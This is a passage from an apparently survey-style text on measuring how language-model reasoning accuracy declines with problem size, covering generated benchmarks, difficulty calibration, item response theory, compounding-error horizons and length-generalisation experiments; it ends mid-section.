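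The benchmark combines four depths and four widths, from 5 to 20, with five numbers of distractors, from 0 to 20. It also varies the correct answer and the topic, giving 960 combinations with three instances each. A program builds the logic, but a language model assigns the meanings and writes the sentences. To catch errors, a language model translates the text back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that the answer has not changed. The researchers also inspected 50 instances by hand and found no inconsistencies.

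Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% correctly and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort 97.4%, and their accuracy declined little even at depth and width 20. The benchmark's largest instances are too small to find these models' limits. Qwen3.5-27B lost about 9 percentage points between the smallest and largest depth and width, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost about 13.

Separate settings are most useful for finding out why accuracy falls. Qwen3-32B scored 76.7% without distractors and 50.4% with 20 of them. But the distractors also made the questions about 600 tokens longer, so length might have been the cause. Zheng and colleagues tested this by adding 600 tokens of the repeated phrase "Unimportant Content" to the questions without distractors. Accuracy was 75.7%, so length alone explains very little of the drop. The padding is easy to recognise and skip, though, so the test doesn't show whether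 600 tokens of ordinary text on another subject would be equally harmless.

The topic can affect accuracy even when all the structural settings stay the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on questions about universities and 77.9% on questions about mathematics. One instance included the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The model used the outside fact that Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of 2, are odd, and reached a conclusion that the premises didn't support.

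The mix of correct answers also affects the score. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 92.0% of the "unknown" questions right but only 11.9% of the "false" ones, because it answered "unknown" to most of those as well. An evaluator could make this benchmark look much easier for the model by including more "unknown" questions.

### Combining dimensions in a formula

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, combine two dimensions into one difficulty score. Their generator, TRACE, states how some events relate in time, for example that A overlaps B and that C takes place during B. It then asks about two events whose relation the model has to infer. There are 13 possible relations between two periods of time. The score is:

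```
difficulty = (number of events)^1.75 × (average weight of the stated relations)
```

The weights reflect the designers' judgment of how hard each relation is to reason about. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" and "after" 1.0, "meets" 1.1, relations such as "starts" and "finishes" 1.5, and relations such as "overlaps" and "during" 2.0. The designers chose the exponent to give the smallest possible problem, with three events, a score of 10. The average weight of all 13 relations is about 1.46, and 3^1.75 × 1.46 is about 10. They didn't base this choice on test results, and a different starting score would have produced a different exponent.

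The benchmark has six levels. Dividing the scores that the instances achieved by (number of events)^1.75 gives the average weights in the last column:

| Target score | Events | Stated relations | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 45 | 7 | 10 | 1.49 |
| 80 | 10 | 22 | 1.44 |
| 115 | 12 | 33 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 14 | 46 | 1.46 |
| 185 | 16 | 60 | 1.45 |

Eight models did worse as the difficulty score rose, with an average correlation of −0.96 between score and accuracy. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm their difficulty measure. But the average weight hardly changes between levels, because the generator first picks the number of events that fits an average weight and then makes small corrections. The correlation therefore shows that models do worse with more events and more stated relations, but it provides almost no evidence about whether "overlaps" is harder than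 "before".

A direct test of the weights would keep the number of events fixed and vary the relations between them. With 12 events, the formula gives a difficulty score of about 77 if every stated relation is "before" or "after", and about 155 if every one is "overlaps" or "during". If the weights are right, models should do much worse on the problems with "overlaps" or "during".

The scoring rule also changes how steeply accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues count a response as correct only if the final answer and every written reasoning step are right. By this standard, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 93.5% at the lowest level to 72.5% at the highest. When only the final answer counted, it fell from 98% to 87.5%. The token limit also affects the results. Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens, and at the highest level DeepSeek-R1's reasoning exceeded this in 74 of 200 responses.

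### Setting difficulty by test results

Choi and colleagues work in the opposite direction, choosing the accuracy they want and then looking for settings that produce it. Their reference model is Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning effort. For each task, they aim for an accuracy of 75% at the Easy level, 50% at Medium and 25% at Hard:

```
calibrate(task, target):
    choose initial settings
    repeat:
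        generate 100 instances with these settings
        accuracy = share that the reference model solves
        if accuracy is within 10 points of target:
            return settings
        adjust the settings
```

Neighbouring levels must also differ by at least 10 points. Eight puzzle types have matching English and Korean versions, and for these the researchers calibrated only the English version and used the same settings for Korean. All 51 directly calibrated levels ended up in range, as the calibration required. Of the 24 Korean levels with copied settings, 21 were also in range, and the other three were too easy by 2 to 7 points.

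To check whether the calibrated settings keep their difficulty on new instances, Choi and colleagues generated 50 fresh instances at each of 24 levels and retested the reference model. The order from Easy to Hard held for every task. Accuracy stayed in range at 20 of the 24 levels and missed by at most 7 points at the other four. Chance can explain misses of this size, because an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 instances. The original calibration used 100 instances, which still leaves a standard error of about 5 points, so the search can stop at settings whose true accuracy lies outside the range.

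The difficulty levels are defined relative to a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash. They mostly keep the same order for other models, but accuracy varies widely. Choi and colleagues tested 15 models and excluded three that solved almost nothing. For the other 12, accuracy fell at each step from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. Averaged over all tasks and levels, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and Solar-100B 14.1%, compared with 52.3% for the reference model.

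The difficulty settings depend on the reference model used to calibrate them. When the researchers recalibrated the English cipher task using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that model scored 82%, 55% and 21% on the three levels. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73%, 11% and 6% on the same instances. Both models' scores fell with each level, but the middle level was much harder for Gemini 3 Flash than for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

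In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, the size measure that Choi and colleagues consider most obvious does not rise steadily from Easy to Hard:

| Puzzle | Size, Easy to Hard | Other changes | Accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 9 × 9 throughout | Given numbers fall from 41 to 33 | 81% to 23% |
| Minesweeper | From 7 × 7–12 × 12 to 9 × 9 | Fewer cells revealed | 76% to 22% |
| Yacht Dice | 12 rounds throughout | Taking the best score each round costs more overall | 76% to 31% |
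| Saju, a traditional calendar task | Same length | More questions of the harder type | 79% to 23% |
| Time | Same length | More questions that need a 60-day cycle | 77% to 19% |
| Cipher, English | From 20–24 letters to 6–10 | Two ciphers in a row instead of one | 75% to 23% |
| Kinship | From 4–5 family links to 2–3 | Irrelevant remarks rise from 15 to 112 | 77% to 31% |

This table shows that designers can make a puzzle much harder without making it larger. It doesn't show that size has no effect, because Choi and colleagues chose which settings to change, and they did increase the size in the other eight types. The count of seven also depends on how one defines size. For example, the hard Kinship puzzles have fewer family links but a much longer conversation, so they are larger by input length.

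### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulties

A benchmark's overall score depends on how many questions it has at each difficulty. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, a mostly easy benchmark will show little difference between them. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark as a distribution of equally weighted questions over a difficulty scale.

To place questions on that scale, they use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

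```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))
```

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0, 50% for difficulty 1, and 12% for difficulty 3. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which model solved which question. If every model answers every question, this method ranks questions in the same order as their failure rates, but changes the distances between them. It can also compare questions that different models answered, because it treats a strong model's failure as better evidence that a question is hard than a weak model's failure.

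For most of the 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models, from one with 1.7 billion parameters to Qwen3.5-397B. They rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest question is at 0 and its hardest at 1.

Their first theorem limits how much a benchmark can distort the difference between two models. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the distribution the evaluator wants. Suppose a benchmark has four questions at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but the evaluator wants them at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The moves are 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.475, so the Wasserstein distance is their average, 0.25.

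Suppose that one model's lead over another grows steadily from 0 points at difficulty 0 to 40 points at difficulty 1. Its average lead is 10 points on the benchmark but 20 points on the distribution the evaluator wants. By the theorem, the error can't exceed the Wasserstein distance times the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. Here the bound is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, which equals the actual error. If the true lead is larger than the bound, the benchmark will rank the two models correctly. Evaluators rarely know how fast the lead changes, so in practice the theorem is mostly a reason to check the benchmark's difficulty distribution.

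The best distribution depends on the purpose. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest choice for evaluators who don't know where on the scale two models differ. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from it. When the researchers removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread more even, the average rank correlation between each benchmark's ordering of the models and the ordering from the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.895.

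The second theorem, mentioned earlier, is that a benchmark can miss an improvement that fits inside its largest gap, because the model's chance of success stays the same on every question in it. If the improvement covers a stretch wider than the largest gap, at least one question must lie inside that stretch, and enough repetitions will reveal the change.

Detecting progress can take many attempts per question. The test that Sun and colleagues use in their proof compares the results on each question before and after training. With 1,000 questions and a 5% limit on false alarms, a 10-point difference on one question exceeds the test's threshold only after about 2,000 attempts per question. Better tests may need fewer, but a benchmark with only one question at the right difficulty is still a poor way to detect progress.

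The largest gap on ZebraLogic's difficulty scale was 0.027, the smallest among the 25 benchmarks, although four of the others have more questions. The largest gap was 0.179 for the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, which has 30 questions, and 0.165 for HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions. Generating puzzles over a wide range of sizes seems to have covered the scale well. But each benchmark's scale ends at its own hardest question, so a small gap doesn't mean that ZebraLogic is still hard enough for the newest models.

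Using a single scale also means assuming that a more able model has a better chance on every question. The results from Zheng and colleagues contradict this. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning beat Qwen3.5-27B by 96.7% to 92.9% on questions about universities, but lost by 77.9% to 93.1% on questions about mathematics with the same logical structure. Giving each model a single ability value cannot account for both results. Sun and colleagues tried statistical models with two or three kinds of ability, but the estimates were mostly unstable. If a generator has several separate settings, examining how difficulty varies with each one is therefore safer than relying on a single scale.

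### How a generator can fill gaps

Sun and colleagues fill gaps in fixed benchmarks by having a language model rewrite existing questions. They test each new version on the same models as before and estimate its difficulty while keeping the models' abilities fixed. They then add the version whose difficulty is closest to the middle of the gap, once human experts have checked it. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the total width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

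Sun and colleagues suggest that designers should plan the spread of difficulties when they build a benchmark. With a generator, a change of settings can take the place of rewriting:

```
fill_gaps(generator, models, widest_allowed):
    generate instances at several settings
    test the models and estimate abilities and difficulties
    while the largest gap is wider than widest_allowed:
        choose settings likely to give a difficulty in that gap
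        generate new instances and test the models on them
        estimate the new difficulties, keeping abilities fixed
        add instances that fall in the gap
```

The generator can also produce hundreds of different instances where there used to be a gap, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask a model the same question thousands of times.

The loop can get stuck if the only setting is a whole number and models find one value easy and the next very hard. Mixing the two sizes brings average accuracy to a middle value, but there may still be few puzzles of medium difficulty. In Choi and colleagues' Inequality puzzles, the model fills a square grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and certain cells are larger or smaller than their neighbours. The Easy level uses only 5 × 5 grids, and the reference model solved 77% of them. In the Medium level, 38% of the grids are 6 × 6, and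 accuracy fell to 58%. If the model still solved 77% of the 5 × 5 grids, it solved only about 27% of the larger ones. The stochastic rounding in Reasoning Core also mixes neighbouring sizes, so it can have the same effect. Producing puzzles of medium difficulty requires a second setting that changes difficulty within one grid size, such as the number of cells already filled in.

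## How accuracy at each size is turned into a measured limit

A test with a generator produces a table of accuracy by size. Here is an invented one, for a model that adds 25 pairs of random numbers at each of six lengths:

| Digits | Correct, of 25 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 100% | 87–100% |
| 20 | 23 | 92% | 75–98% |
| 30 | 17 | 68% | 48–83% |
| 40 | 8 | 32% | 17–52% |
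| 50 | 2 | 8% | 2–25% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 0–13% |

To get a limit from this table, the evaluator chooses a success level, fits a curve, and reports the size at which the curve crosses that level, with a margin of error.

### Fitting the curve

A single row is weak evidence, as the Wilson intervals in the last column show. A Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range of true accuracies that fit the result. With 25 instances at one size, a score near 50% has an interval of about 32% to 68%. The interval narrows to about 40% to 60% with 100 instances and 45% to 55% with 400, so halving the width takes four times as many instances.

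A fitted curve uses all the rows together. A common choice is the logistic curve:

```
P(correct at size N) = 1 / (1 + e^((N − N0) / w))
```

N0 is the size at which accuracy is 50%, and w sets how gradually accuracy falls around it. For the invented table, the best fit is N0 = 35 and w = 5.7, and the 95% interval for N0 is about 32 to 38 digits. The limit is fairly precise even though the model was never given a 35-digit sum.

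The limit depends on the success level. The same curve crosses 80% at 27 digits and 99% at about 9. The 9-digit figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, since a true accuracy of 87% could still produce 25 correct answers out of 25.

These intervals also assume that the instances are independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* put ten problems in each prompt, and the answers within one reply tended to be right or wrong together. The researchers estimated how much this inflated the sampling error and divided the number of instances by a factor of 1.0 to 5.9, depending on the model and task. At a factor of 5, 100 instances count as 20 independent ones. Up to 9% of the replies could not be parsed by a program, mostly at large sizes. The researchers left these out, and counting them as wrong would have moved the fitted limits by at most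 5%.

### Placing instances near the crossing

The evaluator can decide where to test next after seeing the first results:

```
find_crossing(model, level, target_width):
    test a few instances at widely spaced sizes
    repeat:
        fit the curve and compute the interval for the crossing
        if the interval is narrower than target_width:
            return the crossing and its interval
        test fresh instances at sizes near the crossing
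```

In the invented example, another 10-digit sum would add little to the estimate, because the model almost always gets those right. Adding 100 sums at 35 digits would narrow the margin from 3.0 digits either way to about 1.8, while spreading them evenly over the six lengths would narrow it to 2.3. Some of the new instances should still go on both sides of the crossing, to measure how steeply accuracy falls and to reveal irregularities, such as GPT-5's better results on lengths that are multiples of three.

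Binary search is simpler but more sensitive to chance. The evaluator tests one size, moves up if the model passes and down if it fails, and halves the remaining range each time. If passing means 80% correct on 25 instances, a model whose true accuracy at a given size is 70% passes about one time in five, and the search then never returns to smaller sizes.

### The compounding-error model

Many large instances are long chains of small steps, which suggests a way to predict the curve instead of just fitting one. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this falls to a chosen success level s:

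```
p^H = s
H × ln(p) = ln(s)
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly register on a short test, but it lengthens the horizon from 693 steps to 6,931.

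The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects an error.

Under the first assumption, that errors are constant and independent, a task has to become about 22 times as long for success to fall from 90% to 10%. In the invented addition table, the fitted curve falls that far between 22 and 48 digits. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus* tested five real models from 2025 on addition, on shifting every letter of a string by one place, and on multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. On all 19 combinations of model and task with enough data for a curve, accuracy also fell more sharply than constant independent errors allow.

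The logistic curve and three others with a similarly sharp drop fitted about equally well, so the data could not show which curve is right. But their estimates of the length at which accuracy collapses typically agreed within 6%, and within 15% at worst. An evaluator can therefore locate the collapse without knowing which curve is right, as long as the tested sizes don't leave a wide gap around it.

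Accuracy averaged over many models can fall more slowly than a constant error rate would predict. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on generated arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, where each step combined two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If the chance of an error were the same at every step, a model that scored 63% on 5 steps would score about 0.02% on 95. The slower decline may come partly from the averaging, since a strong model can keep the average up at lengths where a weak one fails. It may also come from long instances that are easy to answer. For example, if a procedure only multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, the result after 95 steps usually rounds to zero.

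Steps can also differ in risk. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) propose that most of a model's output is nearly certain to be right and that failures concentrate in a few hard decisions. If a task has ten hard decisions, each with a 5% risk of error, the chance of success is about 60%, whether there are 100 easy steps or 1,000. On this view, the horizon depends on how fast the number of hard decisions grows with the size of the task. They mostly synthesize earlier results and don't measure what share of decisions is hard.

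The evidence on the second assumption depends on where one looks for corrections. Panda and colleagues found that models almost never followed a wrong first answer with a right one. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the reply raised accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. But this leaves out errors that a model fixes in its reasoning before it answers. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. After recovering from one error, they also recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. Corrections lengthen the horizon. A model with 99% accuracy per step that repairs half its errors in time has an effective accuracy of 99.5%, which raises its horizon from 69 steps to 138.

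### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know why models fail on long tasks that seem easy. Researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on large puzzles, which some readers took as a failure of reasoning. Solving a puzzle requires both planning which steps to take and executing them. The running-sum task gives the model the plan, so any failure must come from execution.

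The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a random whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, it falls to −39. The model doesn't have to plan its steps or know anything outside the prompt.

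In the first experiment, open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge. Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers, so the difficulty came from keeping a total up to date while looking things up.

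Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, contrary to the compounding-error model. One possible cause is that the conversation gets longer. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own earlier mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues altered a chosen share of the model's earlier answers to be wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even when that total is wrong, so inherited errors can't lower the score by themselves. For example, if the history gives a false total of 60 and the next word is worth 5, then 65 is right.

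Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Length affected larger models less. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so scale did not eliminate self-conditioning.

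Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, however, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. Alternatively, the models may benefit from starting each turn afresh, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Writing out steps is not enough on its own, since Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, but only because the task requires nothing beyond the latest total.

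Later studies suggest that the problem also affects newer models and tasks other than running sums. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the prompt, and performance dropped by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. The new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. Seeing wrong solutions to the same problem may mislead a model more than seeing a few wrong totals from earlier turns. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when mistakes appear in the context of strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

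The last experiment measured how many words a model can add up in a single reply, with written reasoning allowed. Sinha and colleagues used binary search to find the largest number at which a model was right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every step had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5 would be right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.8%, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in horizon length. GPT-5's 50% horizon would then be near 6,800 steps, but it could be much closer to 2,176 if accuracy fell more sharply with length. Horizons at different success levels therefore can't be compared without the underlying accuracy curves. The researchers tested these models on only 20 to 50 instances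 to save costs, so the small difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 may be due to chance.

Results for newer models come from other tasks, where a step can be far harder than one addition, so they don't fit on the same scale. In *MechReasoner* (2026), a test of reasoning about simulated physical mechanisms, GPT-5.5's score fell by 19.6 to 75 percentage points from the simplest to the most complex problems, depending on the question type. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for 3D worlds where a series of events must unfold correctly. Its results on one task show that whether a model's decline looks gradual or sudden can depend on the software around it. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around 5 steps, but it declined more gradually when the model worked inside the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra also declined gradually in Claude Code, and at 13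 steps both models scored about a fifth of what they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked inside OpenAI's tool, Codex CLI.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on chains of equalities. The generator takes n variables and, for each pair, states with probability q that the two are equal. The model must then decide whether two given variables are equal. For example, a = b, b = c and c = d together imply that a = d, at a depth of three links. The researchers tested more values of q in the range where separate groups of variables merge into one, since errors were most common there.

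With 144 variables, two models differed greatly:

| Links between the variables | Errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | Errors, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | about 0.01% |
| 2 | 58% | not given |
| 3 | about 85% | 0.04% |
| 7 | not given | 0.78% |

After a single link, DeepSeek-V3.2 is wrong 85% of the time, although guessing between the task's two possible answers would be wrong only half the time. Two variables joined by a chain are always equal, so each of these errors is a "no" where the answer is "yes". The model seems to answer "no" whenever the two variables don't appear together in one statement. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on these pairs at every depth, so accuracy by depth means little without the accuracy on pairs that are not equal. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, the success level also has to be well above the 50% that guessing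 reaches, for example 75%.

The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell far more slowly. If the chance of error per link were constant, going from three links to seven would roughly double its error rate, to 0.09%, but the measured rate rose almost 20-fold. If that growth continued, the error rate would reach 50% at about 13 links. This shouldn't count as a measured limit, because it extrapolates far beyond data in which fewer than 1% of answers are wrong. At the hardest setting of q with 144 variables, two newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and GPT-5-mini, were wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 3.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and more than 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning.

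A harder generated task distinguishes among the strongest models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ask models to write complete proofs in a small formal language explained in the prompt. In one task, the premises describe a logic circuit and an observation that could not occur if every part worked, and the model must prove that at least one part is faulty. A strict checker accepts only flawless proofs. A second checker repairs small slips, such as a missing bracket or a mix-up between the left and right halves of a statement, and stops at the first real error in logic.

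| Model | Accuracy with repairs | Strict accuracy | With repairs, as problems grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 44% | Nearly perfect even on the largest |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 12% | Declines gently |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 3% | Declines gently |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 5% | Falls steeply |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 3% | Falls below 40% on the largest |
| o3 | 39% | 6% | Falls below 40% on the largest |

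Arkoudas and Batzoglou sorted the 200 problems into size bands with at least 30 in each. In a band of 30, a score near 50% has an uncertainty interval of about 33% to 67%, so the exact size at which a model's accuracy crosses 50% is uncertain. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and o3 is much too large to be due to chance. But the test gives only a lower bound on Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit, because its accuracy stayed well above 50% at every size tested.

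The limit also depends heavily on the checker. With strict checking, Gemini 3.1 Pro fails more than half of the problems overall. The repaired score better measures whether a model finds a proof, while the strict score better measures whether it can write one without small mistakes.

These proofs can also be used to check whether slips are independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 5.7 repairable slips per 100 lines. If slips were independent, about 3% of 60-line proofs would have none, yet 44% of the model's proofs passed the strict checker. Its slips must therefore cluster in some proofs. This makes a model's step accuracy a poor guide to its success on whole problems. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest slips per line of any model, 3.9 per 100, but solved only 14% of the problems even with repairs.

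### When models may not write out their reasoning

DeepSeek-V3.2's collapse after one link shows how little some models can do without written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they asked models for the sum of several words in a single reply. None of the models they tested without written reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, managed more than 100. A ban on written reasoning can be hard to enforce. Some Qwen3 models wrote out the calculation in the space reserved for the answer, which the researchers counted as an error.

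Some models handle larger instances than DeepSeek-V3.2 before their accuracy collapses. Gemini 3 Flash, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues group with the non-reasoning models, was wrong at most about 22% of the time on the equality task with 144 variables.

In theory, a limit is expected because a language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a task inherently requires a long sequence of steps, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. Adding a list of numbers is not such a task, because a network can in principle add many of them in parallel. A future model might therefore learn to add long lists without written reasoning, which would remove the limit of six words.

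Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), which is probably harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply considerably longer chains with it.

The running sums, matrix products and equality questions are all generated. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) instead limits written reasoning on two fixed sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC. With at most 32 tokens per reply, three models still scored 68–95%. Many of the questions depend more on knowledge than on a chain of steps, and neither set has a size parameter, so we can't use the scores to measure how many steps a model can take without writing them out.

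## Training on small instances and testing on larger ones

Researchers who train their own model can ensure that some test instances are larger than any it was trained on, which outsiders can't check for a commercial model. The researchers choose a size L, train only on instances up to L, and then test on new instances up to L and above it. Success above L is called length generalisation, whether size is measured in digits, disks or nodes.

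The test up to L is a control. If accuracy is low there, the model hasn't learned the task, and failures above L are weak evidence of poor length generalisation. Rivadeneira Quintero's small model was accurate on sums within its training range, so its poor results on longer ones are a failure of length generalisation.

### Three early tests

In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka trained networks to reproduce sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit patterns from memory. An LSTM, a standard network at the time, failed soon after 20 patterns. The Neural Turing Machine, which has a separate memory that it can read and write, copied sequences of 30 and 50 patterns with very few mistakes. At 120, it output one pattern twice, which shifted every later pattern by one place.

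The network had learned to write each pattern to the next memory location, then return to the start and read the locations in order. This procedure works for any sequence that fits in the 128 memory locations. The published examples show only one sequence per length, which is weak evidence of accuracy. A follow-up, *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016), used 10,000 random sequences per length. In a representative set, it reports a maximum error of one bit and no shifted sequences, even at length 120.

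Success can also depend on which aspect of size increases. In a second task, the network had to copy a sequence several times and then output an end marker. Training used sequences of at most ten patterns and at most ten repetitions. The network handled longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions, it kept copying but output the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh, instead of only after the last.

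*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 generated commands such as "jump around left twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best result on these longer commands was 20.8% correct. Part of the problem was that the network stopped at the wrong point. When given the correct number of actions, it got 60.2% right, with 96% on the shortest test sequences and 23% on the longest.

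SCAN's length test also has a flaw, because most of it requires new combinations of words as well as longer outputs. The command "walk around left thrice" alone takes 24 actions, which is over the training limit, so the training set has no commands of this form. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test commands contain this form. It is therefore unclear whether the low score comes from the new combinations or the longer outputs. This mistake is easy to make with a generator, because limiting one quantity can remove whole types of instance without anyone noticing.

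In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics problem. Their best network averaged 76% on new questions from the training range and 50% on an extrapolation set with larger numbers or more of them. Only some question types have an extrapolation version, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks and the 26-point difference is not a like-for-like drop.

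Performance varied by problem type. The networks could add larger numbers than those in training, but failed completely when a sum contained more numbers than any training sum. They also failed on some sums within the training range. After training on sums of up to ten numbers, they could add seven varied numbers correctly but answered 6 when asked to add seven ones.

### Why accuracy falls above the training range

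One purely technical cause of failure on longer inputs is that the model hasn't been trained on the later positions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs extra information about the order of its tokens, and a common method gives each position its own learned vector. If no training text is longer than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 never gets trained. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) gives this as the reason a convolutional network, which also had learned positions, scored near 0% on SCAN's length test.

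Models can fail on longer instances because some positions in the text window were never trained. Researchers can remove this cause by placing short training examples at random points in a long window. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) did this in all their experiments in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, and their models still failed on longer instances of some tasks.

Another cause is that the model may learn a procedure that works only up to a certain size. One example is parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. A simple program can read the string one digit at a time and switch between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take an extra step for every extra digit. It could instead count all the 1s in parallel and learn which totals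 are even. But strings of up to 30 digits contain at most 30 1s, so a model trained only on them may not learn whether a total of 31 is even or odd.

Several rules may also fit the training data and differ only on larger instances. Suppose the task is to count from a start number to an end number, and every training example has 20 numbers. "Stop after 20 numbers" then fits the data as well as "stop at the end number". Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found no length generalisation on counting when all training sequences had the same length. Addition problems with random digits rarely have a long chain of carries, so a model that checks only a few columns for a carry gets most of them right.

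### Predicting which tasks extrapolate

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to predict whether a transformer trained on small instances will solve larger ones. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of the programming language RASP. RASP programs can be translated into the weights of a transformer, and like a transformer that answers without intermediate steps, they have no loops. RASP-L also limits calculations with positions. For example, a program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not compute the middle of a sequence.

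Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer instances if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only within the training range. They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks:

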